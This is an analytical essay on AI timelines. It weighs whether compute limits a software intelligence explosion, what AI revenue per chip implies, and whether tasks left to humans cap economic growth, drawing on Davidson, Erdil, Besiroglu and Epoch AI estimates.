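Davidson finds a ceiling below 10x implausible and one below 30x somewhat implausible, so he thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. But he assumes equal weights. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, an elasticity of 0.83 gives a ceiling of only 7.6x, which he would find implausible. By his reasoning, the elasticity would then have to be even closer to 1.

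His case against the lowest ceilings is fairly strong. Economists usually estimate the elasticity where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, and an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. Their estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. In a survey by Lifland and Kokotajlo, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as a company's best instead of its median. The median answer was six times, which is above the manufacturing ceiling. Eight guesses aren't much evidence, but better judgement about which experiments to run could plausibly speed up progress that much.

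Davidson adds that elasticities tend to be higher over longer periods, because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Factories might take decades to reorganise, but he thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if they have to test the changes with slow experiments.

Researchers can keep gaining from smaller experiments only if they keep shrinking them. If they learned to predict the results of large runs from runs a tenth of the size they use now, they could do ten times as many, but another tenfold gain would require runs a tenth of that size. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that repeated shrinking gets risky, because small tests can miss the methods that matter most. Better code also has a limit, because it can't make a chip run faster than its maximum speed.

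More efficient algorithms could ease the compute limit for longer. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments then grows along with the number of AI researchers, so the elasticity no longer determines whether progress can accelerate. A thousand times the researchers with a thousand times the experiments would produce a thousand times the research effort at any elasticity, because both inputs have grown equally.

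More efficient algorithms don't let a company run more experiments on the same compute if those experiments must stay close to the size of its largest training runs. For example, if each experiment has to use 1% of the largest run's compute, making both more efficient doesn't make room for more experiments. So whether researchers can keep learning from models well below the frontier matters more than whether thought can replace experiments in general.

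Davidson argues from history that smaller experiments can sustain progress. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms kept improving. Gundlach and colleagues' findings weaken this argument, because if much of the measured improvement came from larger compute budgets, steady progress doesn't show that research could manage with fewer near-frontier experiments.

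*Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* supports Erdil's argument that compute is the bottleneck by citing up to 100,000 GPU-days of experiments per past breakthrough, but a cluster of 100,000 chips supplies that many in a day. If compute is the bottleneck, most of it must go to the many experiments that fail, or to experiments that have grown with the models.

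### The odds of a tenfold speed-up

In April 2025, Erdil gave about a 10% chance that within a decade algorithmic progress would run ten times as fast for at least a few consecutive months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. If efficiency normally triples in a year, a tenfold speedup would raise it about 16-fold in three months. He thought such an acceleration about as likely as not if his objections failed. His 10% estimate therefore implies roughly 80% confidence that at least one objection holds, which is rather high for arguments he described as not very strong.

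Forethought estimates a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. That is also about ten times the usual pace, but it has to last longer than the few months in Erdil's estimate. Davidson gives no date by which this would happen, so the two probabilities aren't strictly comparable. They do overlap at 10%, though, and Davidson wasn't sure that he disagreed with Epoch AI's sceptics about the conclusion.

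Davidson also expects limited compute to have little effect while AI labour is only ten to a thousand times the human contribution. His formula suggests a larger effect. With equal weights on labour and compute, and compute held fixed, a thousandfold rise in labour multiplies research effort by 32 if the elasticity of substitution is 1, but only by about 10 if it is 0.83. Even a tenfold increase would be large, so limited compute could remove two-thirds of the speed-up and still leave enough to bring milestones forward.

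### Experiments that could measure the bottleneck

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose three kinds of experiments to settle the question. An AI company could randomly assign compute budgets to its researchers and compare how much each group discovers. Other experiments could test whether methods developed in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones. A third set would separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data, because software progress that depends on data gives less reason to expect an explosion.

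Only a few companies can afford to run these experiments at the frontier, and they have commercial reasons to keep the results private. Ho and Whitfill suggest a cheaper check, using existing records to see whether most progress comes from the companies with the most compute or follows particular researchers wherever they work.

Cunningham and colleagues propose randomly varying both labour and compute, perhaps using AI labour to save money. Their cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

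Doubling is probably too small a change to reveal much about the elasticity of substitution, because with equal weights the CES formula gives very similar results for very different elasticities.

| Increase in labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.33x | 1.41x | 1.46x |
| 10-fold | 1.8x | 3.2x | 4.3x |
| 100-fold | 2.0x | 10x | 30x |

No manager can estimate the effect of doubling a team to within a few percent. Making the team ten or a hundred times larger would easily distinguish the cases, and a company can do this far more cheaply with AI agents than with people. But the agents would have to be good enough to do the research, or the experiment would measure their weaknesses instead of the shortage of compute.

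### The bet on training time

The second bet in *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* resolves in mid-2027. The side with short timelines wins if the fastest training runs then finish in a quarter of the time that equally large runs took 18 months earlier, without a finer chip manufacturing process.

As a reader of the post objected, larger clusters alone could be enough to win the bet. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while Epoch AI finds that the runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year. The clusters' computing power must therefore have grown about 3.6-fold a year, or nearly sevenfold in 18 months. A company that repeated an 18-month-old run on its new cluster could finish in about a seventh of the time with no improvement in software.

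The bet also doesn't define "equally large". If it means the same number of operations, better algorithms hardly help, because their main benefit is to reduce the number of operations needed. If it means equal capability, ordinary progress is enough, without any acceleration. Efficiency that triples every year rises 5.2-fold in 18 months, which cuts training time on the same chips to less than a quarter.

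Companies have used their larger clusters to train larger models rather than to train models of the same size faster. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that the trend toward longer runs would reach that limit around 2027. Companies might then add chips faster to keep their runs short, which would favor short timelines for reasons unrelated to software.

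A better test would hold research compute constant and measure how quickly the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls. A shortage of power or money could create these conditions. If a company's research compute stayed constant for a year and its algorithms improved much more than threefold, the compute objection would look much weaker.

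## How much economic value a unit of compute produces

Compute also limits how much work AI can do once it is trained. Each copy takes up hardware while it works, so an AI that could do every remote job would still replace few people if each copy needed ten expensive chips. Erdil expects such AI to start out no better than the human brain at turning computation into economic value, and not much faster than people at most jobs. Forecasters with short timelines expect one chip to do the work of many people soon after AI can do their jobs.

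### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that much of what people find hard, such as arithmetic, is easy for machines, while much of what people do without thinking is hard for machines. The usual explanation is that over hundreds of millions of years, evolution shaped brains for seeing, moving and coping with surprises, but not for arithmetic.

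Machines should therefore have their biggest advantage at tasks the brain is badly adapted to, and that advantage should shrink as AI takes on tasks the brain does well. According to Erdil, computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the kind of work done by Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports. If the pattern continues, AI will have hardly any advantage in the last remote jobs it learns to do.

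In Patel's podcast interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, Erdil adds the example of Claude playing the video game Pokémon Red. Claude could probably give decent advice to someone stuck in Mount Moon, an area of the game, but it got stuck there for 48 hours when it played the game itself. Erdil also notes that many early milestones in AI, such as chess, involved complex reasoning in a narrow setting, so success at reasoning might be weak evidence of success at acting in an unfamiliar setting.

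The paradox seems a good guide to what AI costs when it can first do a task, but it is a much worse guide to the cost a few years later, because engineers keep making the same ability cheaper.

### As many chips as brains

Erdil estimates that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as one H100 at 16-bit precision. At that rate, the world's eight billion brains together perform roughly 10²⁵ operations a second. Nobody has measured the brain's computing power directly, and the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower.

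He projects that a dollar will buy 3 × 10²⁰ operations in 20 years' time. If the world then spends $10 trillion a year on data-centre compute, it will have

$$\frac{3\times10^{20}\times10^{13}}{3.15\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds}} \approx 10^{26}\ \text{operations a second}$$

or about ten times as much as all human brains. Erdil takes this as a good default point for AI work to overtake human work in economic importance.

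His projected price can be reproduced from an H100 that rents for $2 an hour. It delivers 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, and 20 years of 30% annual improvement multiplies that by 190. At 40% a year, $10 trillion would buy the same computing power about five years sooner, around 2040. The tenfold margin over human brains makes a bigger difference. Without it, $10 trillion a year would buy enough compute by about 2036, even at 30% annual improvement.

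Spending may not reach $10 trillion a year by then, so another approach is to start from the chips that exist. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Matching all human brains would take 500 times as many. The next table shows when the stock would reach that size if it grows 2.5-fold every year, and when it would if growth slows to 1.4-fold a year after 2028.

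| Compute an AI worker needs | Growth stays at 2.5-fold | Growth slows after 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a brain's | Spring 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| As much as a brain | Late 2032 | Spring 2039 |
| Ten times a brain's | Spring 2035 | Early 2046 |

A tenfold error in the estimated compute per AI worker shifts the date by two and a half years during the boom and by about seven years after it ends. The table assumes that every chip runs AI workers. If half the chips were used for research instead, the dates would be nine months to two years later.

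Matching every brain on Earth is also too high a target for remote work. Erdil says that AI will need at least as much compute as the people who now do remote jobs, but then counts everyone, including children, pensioners and farmers. Suppose a tenth of humanity does such jobs. People also work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, while chips can run all the time. Adjusting for both cuts the requirement 44-fold, and the stock of chips would then be large enough in 2028. The brain comparison is therefore compatible with dates from 2028 to 2046, depending on assumptions that nobody can check yet, so it adds little support for Erdil's date of 2045.

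### Revenue per chip

Erdil has a more direct argument, based on revenue per chip. In April 2025 he put the world's supply at a few million H100 equivalents and AI revenue at a few tens of billions of dollars a year. That is about $10,000 per chip a year, close to world output per person. He concluded that AI wasn't orders of magnitude more productive than a typical worker. He added that the figure hadn't grown since ChatGPT launched, although the models had improved dramatically, and that he wouldn't be surprised if it fell by 2030.

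If each chip generates $10,000 a year, two billion chips would be needed to produce the $20 trillion that Erdil's milestone requires. The stock of chips would reach that size around the end of 2030 if it kept growing 2.5-fold a year, or in mid-2034 if growth slowed after 2028. At $100,000 per chip, 200 million chips would be enough, and the stock could reach that size by mid-2028.

His starting figure was probably too high. Epoch AI now estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, which implies that manufacturers had sold almost seven million H100 equivalents by the start of that year. Revenue of $20–40 billion works out to only $3,000 to $6,000 per H100 equivalent.

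*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that generative AI was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026. The firm used data on more than 1,000 companies and tried to avoid double-counting revenue, according to *New data suggests AI investments are starting to pay off*. If chip sales kept growing at their recent rate and each chip took three months to install, about 26 million H100 equivalents were running by then.

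| Who and when | Annual revenue | H100 equivalents | Revenue per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, early 2025 | $20–40 billion | 6.7 million | $3,000–6,000 |
| World, June 2026 | $175 billion | 26 million | $6,700 |
| OpenAI, end of 2023 | $2 billion | 0.1 million | $20,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | $5.5 billion | 0.4 million | $14,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | $21 billion | 1.7 million | $12,000 |
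| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $40 billion | 4 million | $10,000 |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | $9 billion | 1 million | $9,000 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 2.4 million | $28,000 |

The chip counts for the third quarter assume that both companies are quadrupling their compute this year, as Epoch AI expects. Anthropic may have had more than a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, which would lower both of its figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips into H100s by their peak speed in 8-bit calculations, which can differ from their speed in use. Most of its estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

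OpenAI's record fits Erdil's expectation very well, because its revenue per chip halved in three years while its models improved enormously. Anthropic's record doesn't fit, because its revenue per chip roughly tripled in nine months. Part of the difference comes from accounting. When customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its share. Those sales also run on chips that neither company's chip count includes, and including them might add about 25% to each count.

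Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose about threefold between autumn 2025 and early 2026, and has hardly changed since. The company spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026, $6 billion in the second and, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, nearly $10 billion in the third. It earned about $1.60 per dollar of compute in the first quarter, $1.90 in the second and $1.70 in the third. In the third quarter of 2025 it probably earned less than $0.60, if its compute spending has quadrupled since, as Epoch AI's trend implies.

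You and Bye plausibly suggest that the cause was coding agents reaching a critical level of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, much as chatbots had with ChatGPT. This supports the idea that revenue per chip jumps when AI becomes reliable enough for a new kind of work. But the jump was threefold rather than tenfold, and it came in AI's best market.

### Which chips to count

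World averages understate generative AI revenue per chip because they include chips used for other work. Meta, for example, uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements, and Exponential View's revenue total excludes what those chips earn. Epoch AI thinks the five AI developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. If only half of the 26 million chips were used for generative AI, revenue per chip in June was about $13,000 instead of $6,700.

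Company averages have a similar problem because they include chips that train models or run experiments, which generate no revenue directly. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, a short post on Dwarkesh Patel's site, cites Epoch AI's finding that about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to serving users, and puts the share at 50% or more now. Based on those shares, each chip OpenAI used to serve users generated about $55,000 at the end of 2024 and about $20,000 in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic also uses half of its compute to serve users, each of its serving chips generates about $56,000.

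The right measure depends on the forecaster's question. Revenue per serving chip is closer to what an AI worker produces, while revenue per chip overall determines whether companies can afford to keep expanding. A company can raise the overall figure by doing less research, which would slow later progress.

### The case for much more value per chip

Erdil concedes that AI workers will have advantages over people. Each person has to learn a job separately, whereas a company can train a model once and run as many copies as its chips allow. *Counting AGIs* quotes Amodei's prediction that the hardware used to train a model could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected a leading company to use 6% of its compute to run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027.

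Those million copies would do as much thinking as 50 million people. If the company had 27 million H100 equivalents, as OpenAI would after two more years of fourfold growth, each would do as much thinking as about 30 people. Erdil estimates that one H100 equivalent does as much thinking as one person. The difference between these estimates explains much of the disagreement about how quickly capable AI could spread through the economy.

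Training a model once removes the need to teach each copy, but it doesn't close the gap because every copy still needs compute to run. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they used frontier models. About 135 million H100 equivalents should have shipped by then if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, so each agent would need the equivalent of 0.8 to 4 H100s. Erdil's guess of one falls within that range, although an agent may think several times faster than a person. With efficient open models, however, the same memory could run billions of agents.

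Agents cost so much to run partly because they work with long records of what they have done and read. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6, a leading open model. The chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second when each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million when it contained 128,000. The same hardware therefore produces one-fortieth as much text for agents with long records as for a chatbot answering short questions, which supports Erdil's claim that AI gets more expensive as its tasks become more like jobs.

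Even Epoch AI's lower figure would be a large workforce. Running around the clock at human speed, 33 to 171 million agents could work as many hours as 145 to 750 million full-time employees. There could then be enough hardware in 2028 to automate a large share of remote work, if the agents were good enough to do it.

AI companies could also start with the best-paid jobs. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* calculates that an H100 that could run a human-level software engineer should rent for more than $250,000 a year, or 15 times the spot price. The post points out that economists generally don't find that skilled immigration lowers wages in the long run, so ten million extra engineers might not push that value down. One reader replied that the argument works best for software, where everything happens on a computer. AI can speed up the design of a drug, but someone still has to test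 it on patients. He thought the $250,000 might fall to $50,000 once coding agents took over.

Erdil answers that AI already has these advantages and still earns little per chip. This was a good reply in 2025, but Anthropic's jump has since weakened it.

### What Erdil's readers replied

Several readers of Erdil's essay criticized its comparison between chips and brains. One objected that the market for compute keeps revenue per chip low. Companies keep buying chips as long as the next one earns more than it costs, so the revenue from the last chip ends up near its price, however valuable the best uses are. An H100 that rents for $2 an hour costs about $17,500 a year, which is the same order of magnitude as Erdil's $10,000. By this logic, revenue per chip reflects the price of compute and is only indirect evidence of what AI can do.

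The same reader thought AI would be far more productive per operation in a few important fields, because the smartest people are scarce and AI can think faster than they can. Companies can already pay more to run a model over ten times faster. If speed is valuable, they will use scarce chips to run fast AI in those fields well before they automate every office job, and AI may be superhuman by the time they get to the rest. This seems right about where companies will use their chips, but it would shorten the wait for full automation only if fast AI in a few fields also sped up everything else, including chip production.

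Another reader asked why AI should need as much compute as a brain. Part of Erdil's argument is that AI needs more examples than people do to learn the same thing, but this affects the compute needed to train a model, not to run it. The objection is sound for today's models but would be weaker for AI that had to keep learning on the job.

The disagreement was smaller than it sounds. The reader who stressed speed gave a 65–70% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years, while Erdil gave 30%. The reader also gave roughly a 25–30% chance of AGI within three years and guessed that Erdil's would be very low.

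### Price per token and price per task

The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen fast. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts the drop at 9-fold to 900-fold *a year*, depending on the level of performance. If even the slowest of those yearly rates applied to AI workers, a copy that needed ten times as much compute as a brain would need about as much as a brain a year later. The delay from Moravec's paradox would then be about a year, rather than the two and a half to seven years in the earlier table.

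But a job requires completed tasks, not tokens. If people check every result, the cost of a completed task is roughly

$$\text{cost per task} = \frac{\text{price per token}\times\text{tokens per attempt} + \text{cost of checking}}{\text{success rate}}$$

Tokens per attempt have risen as the price per token has fallen. *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* reports that agentic models use 10 to 1,000 times as many reasoning tokens per answer as older ones. A tenfold fall in the price per token would then leave the price per answer somewhere between unchanged and 100 times higher. The newer answers are usually much better, though, and older abilities still get cheaper as token prices fall, even while the newest ones stay expensive because they use more tokens.

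Some companies' AI bills per employee already approach wages. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers may use up to $300 worth of tokens a day, or $75,000 over 250 working days. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's staff averaged about a million output tokens a day, or about $60 at the same prices. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, the agents cost about $22.50 per hour of work but got much further than the two human researchers. Frontier AI can be much better value than a person at demanding work, though it isn't thousands of times cheaper, as it is at translation.

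Success rates may matter more than token prices from now on. If, hypothetically, an attempt costs $10 in tokens and $20 in human checking, and half of all attempts succeed, a completed task costs $60. Halving the price per token lowers that to $50, while raising the success rate to 90% lowers it to $33. If the agent is also reliable enough at that rate for people to stop checking its work, the cost drops to about $11. This is why forecasters with short timelines expect a sudden jump in value once agents are reliable. Agents are not yet that reliable. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

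Prices for frontier models could even rise for a while. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. It expects heavy users to pay more for the best models and everyone else to move to smaller ones, which keep improving. This shortage would raise revenue per chip but also slow the spread of AI into jobs where the work is worth less than the compute costs.

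### The bet on $100,000 per chip

The third bet in *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* is on whether revenue per deployed H100 will pass $100,000 by the end of 2027. The sceptics win if it stays close to $10,000, but the post doesn't specify who wins if it lands in between, at $40,000 for example. It also doesn't specify whose chips count, which a reader pointed out by asking whether the $10,000 was an average across all AI or the revenue from one more chip.

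If the bet is settled on a world average, the side with short timelines will almost certainly lose. About 110 million H100 equivalents should be running by the end of 2027, and to average $100,000 each they would have to earn $11 trillion a year. That is more than half of Erdil's figure for total remote work wages, so the short-timelines side could hardly win this version of the bet before the economy had been transformed.

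Anthropic alone has a better chance, but not a good one. A company's revenue per chip is

$$\frac{\text{revenue}}{\text{chips}} = \frac{s\,p}{1-m}$$

where *p* is the yearly rent of a chip, *s* is the share of chips that serve customers and *m* is the profit margin after paying for those chips. With *p* at about $17,000 and *s* at one half, revenue of $100,000 per chip requires a margin of 91%. If rents doubled, 83% would be enough. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* guesses that Anthropic already earns more than 80% on its Fable models, and reports that Google pays SpaceX about twice the spot price for a large block of chips.

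Recent growth points to a much lower figure. Anthropic's revenue is growing about 4.7-fold a year and its compute spending fourfold. If chips grow as fast as spending, revenue per chip rises by only about 17% a year and will be near $34,000 at the end of 2027. The post also discusses a case where the earlier tenfold trend continues and revenue reaches $1 trillion by then. Even in that case, each chip would earn only $60,000 to $90,000, and only the chips that serve customers would pass $100,000.

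If the bet fails, it will be weak evidence for long timelines, because competition could pass most of the value on to customers, as it has with many technologies, and companies could install chips quickly enough to keep revenue per chip low while AI took over a great deal of work. Rents are also useful evidence because they show what buyers will pay for one more chip. In 2025 a reader of the post estimated from the share price of CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, that investors expected H100 prices to fall by 10–30% a year. Spot rents for AI chips have risen by more than 40% since February 2026, so compute has become more valuable than those investors seem to have expected. Rents would still have to grow about sixfold to reach $100,000 a year.

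## Whether the tasks left to humans hold back growth

Economic growth depends on the work that chips can't do yet, as well as on how much work each chip can do. Many economists expect the remaining human tasks to hold back the whole economy. Their opponents expect AI to take over nearly all tasks fairly soon, and think output could multiply several times even before that. Both sides use much the same equations, so it is easier than usual to see where they disagree.

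### Cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol gave the example of a half-hour horn quintet, which takes five musicians a total of two and a half hours of work to perform. No invention has reduced that. Factory workers, meanwhile, produce more every year and earn higher wages. Concert halls have to raise musicians' pay too, or lose them to other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods.

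Suppose factories' output per worker grows by 4% a year and musicians' doesn't grow at all. If people keep going to concerts, they spend a growing share of their income on them, and the economy's growth slows, an effect called cost disease. The economy grows by 2% a year when factories and concerts each get half of all spending, but by only 0.4% when concerts get 90%.

Wages can rise this way even in partly automated jobs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) notes that machines already pour the coffee, yet baristas in Washington, D.C., earned $17.47 an hour plus tips, while the average wage in India was $2 to $3. Baristas' pay reflects how productive the rest of the American economy is.

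Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2017 and showed that growth could stay steady even if AI automated nearly all tasks. Charles Jones, in a passage quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Ramani and Wang took up the argument in their 2023 essay, *Why transformative AI is really, really hard to achieve*.

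Computers are an obvious precedent for AI, but they are weak evidence about what happens when AI takes over new tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year. Much of that gain in power went into tasks that computers had already taken over, and once a task costs almost nothing, making it even cheaper adds very little to output.

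### Making half of all tasks free

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a model in which the economy combines many tasks:

$$Y = \left(\int_0^1 I_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

*Y* is output and *I*ᵢ is the amount of labour and equipment that goes into task *i*. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, now measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes

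$$Y = \frac{1}{\int_0^1 \frac{1}{I_i}\,di}$$

If every task gets one unit of input, output is 1. If AI then does half the tasks for free and in unlimited amounts, those tasks drop out of the sum, which falls to one half, and output rises to 2. If the freed workers move to the other tasks, each of these gets two units of input, the sum falls to a quarter, and output rises to 4.

When people still do a share *f* of the tasks, output rises by a factor of

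$$f^{-\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}} \text{ if workers stay put}, \qquad f^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}} \text{ if they move.}$$

At an elasticity of 0.2, making half the tasks free raises output only 1.2-fold if workers stay put and 2.4-fold if they move.

| Share of tasks left to people | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.2, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 4x | 2.4x |
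| 25% | 4x | 16x | 5.7x |
| 10% | 10x | 100x | 18x |
| 5% | 20x | 400x | 42x |
| 1% | 100x | 10,000x | 316x |

So the tasks left to humans limit output, but that limit can be very high. Over 20 years, a fourfold rise in output is growth of 7% a year, and even a 2.4-fold rise is 4.4% a year.

Assuming that AI does automated tasks for free overstates the gains from automation. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI multiplied the input to each task by at most ten, output couldn't rise more than tenfold, even with full automation. A shortage of chips could therefore limit growth as much as a shortage of human labour.

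The elasticity is also a guess, because nobody has measured it for a whole economy's tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu borrow the range of 0.45 to 0.87 from studies of labour and capital, as Davidson did for AI research. At 0.87, the formula implies that making half of all tasks free would raise output 200-fold, which is hard to believe. The lower half of the range gives more sensible results.

Making tasks free also adds little to output if they are a small part of the economy. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by 2% if nobody changed jobs and by 4% if the freed workers moved to other work. An Automated Coder could therefore arrive without visibly affecting growth, unless cheap software also helped automate other work.

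### Approaching full automation

If workers can move freely between tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output quadruples each time the share of tasks left to humans halves. A fall from 10% to 5% therefore raises output by the same factor as a fall from 100% to 50%. The growth rate then depends on how fast the human share shrinks, and two simple assumptions about that pace give opposite results.

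| Share of tasks left to people | Growth if AI takes over 1% of all original tasks each year | Growth if AI takes over 1% of the remaining tasks each year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% | 2% |
| 20% | 11% | 2% |
| 10% | 23% | 2% |
| 5% | 56% | 2% |

The last column shows the steady growth that Aghion, Jones and Jones described. Automation never ends, but it takes over fewer new tasks each year, and people still do 5% of tasks after 300 years. AI would have to take over 2.4% of the remaining tasks each year for the economy to grow 5% a year, and about 12% for it to grow 30%.

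Erdil and Besiroglu expect something closer to the middle column. They reason that automating the last tasks adds the most value because it removes the final bottlenecks, so automation at a constant pace produces slow growth at first and extremely fast growth at the end. If full automation is possible, they find it difficult to construct a scenario without explosive growth. That seems right, but someone who expects full automation in 2100 can accept it without changing any forecast for this half of the century.

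Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the largest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation is about ten orders of magnitude of effective training compute, which counts improvements in both hardware and software. If effective compute keeps growing 17.5-fold a year, AI would cross that gap in eight years. If compute growth falls to 1.4-fold a year while algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, it would take 14 or 15 years. If algorithmic progress also slows to 1.5-fold a year, it would take 31 years, close to the 30 to 40 that Erdil and Besiroglu consider the slowest likely case. Even then, if output rose 100-fold over those 31 years, growth would average 16% a year.

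The ten orders of magnitude come from earlier forecasts, mainly by Cotra and Davidson, not from measurement. They also measure progress in compute, which may be the wrong unit for a task such as plumbing, where the obstacle could be a lack of data or good robot hands.

### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output rising by at least 30% a year. Their main argument is that investment can increase the number of machines but not people, a limit that AI able to replace workers would remove. A company could then double its machines and its workforce together, and would presumably produce about twice as much.

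A richer economy can also pay for more research, which raises productivity. Suppose output rises by *β* percent when all machines, including AI workers, increase by 1%. Erdil and Besiroglu take the return to research from a 2020 study of the US economy, which implies that 1% more research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32%. Growth accelerates if

$$\beta + 0.32 > 1$$

so *β* only has to exceed 0.68. If copying everything doubles output, *β* is 1, which leaves plenty of room for error.

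The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that the 0.32 would last. It expects the return to research to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, much as migrant workers in Qatar earn very little because their supply is unlimited. The same 2020 study found that research productivity in the US halves every 13 years. The 0.32 already reflects that decline, but economists have observed it only while research inputs grew slowly. If the return fell to zero, growth would stop accelerating, though it could still be fast.

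Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument covers that case. Without any technological progress, growth still exceeds 30% a year if AI workers are cheap enough to build:

$$\text{cost per AI worker} \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

Here *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. In 2023 they estimated that the hardware to match a human brain cost about $15,000, so saving 20% of output would have been enough. If matching a brain takes ten times as much compute, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced.

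Epoch AI's recent estimates put the cost near the lower of those two figures. An agent needs the equivalent of 0.8 to 4 H100s, and by running around the clock it can work as many hours as 4.4 employees. At $30,000 per H100, the price Erdil and Besiroglu used, the chips cost $5,500 to $27,000 per worker replaced. The required savings rate is then 10 to 30%, compared with the quarter or so of its output that the world invests now. This rough calculation ignores power and buildings and assumes that agents can do the whole job. Automating physical work would cost more. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial robot, which would raise the required savings rate to 75% if each robot replaced only one worker.

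Land and energy seem unlikely to stop growth early. Built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of the Earth's habitable land, and sunlight delivers roughly a thousand times the energy people use. Even without gains in efficiency, output could rise nearly 100-fold.

After considering nine objections, Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth this century was "about as likely as not" if AI could do nearly all work, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonable. The Foundation for American Innovation finds sustained growth of 30% hard to imagine but expects a temporary speed-up that could be "quite dramatic". Both views allow for a couple of years of growth above 5%, the milestone that Erdil and Barnett forecast. Disagreement about explosive growth therefore matters less for the date of that milestone than disagreement about when automation will happen.

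### Loops through the wider economy

Broad automation could also speed up AI progress. Higher output pays for more chips and robots, which produce more output. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with a technological one, in which discoveries in one field make research in others more productive. In its model, growth becomes explosive when the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

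Loops that are too weak on their own can be strong enough together. In an invented example, making AI software 10% better increases the amount of software progress each year by 7% and the amount of chip progress by 4%. Better chips have the same effects in reverse. If only software improves, its growth rate falls, because progress rises by 7% while the level it has to build on has risen by 10%. If both improve by 10%, yearly progress in each rises by 11%, and growth accelerates. (Davidson and colleagues' general condition does the same sum for any number of fields. It requires the largest eigenvalue of the table of effects, here 1.1, to exceed 1.)

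Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on recent trends in AI progress, in which AI fully automates software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. In the equations, output still becomes infinite within six years. They add that bottlenecks don't change the conclusion if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, but sceptics dispute how fast it will advance.

A review by Trammell and Korinek puts more weight on physical production. They find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, while automating research alone might not. Both papers can be right, because even 5% automation elsewhere lets the software loop affect the rest of the economy.

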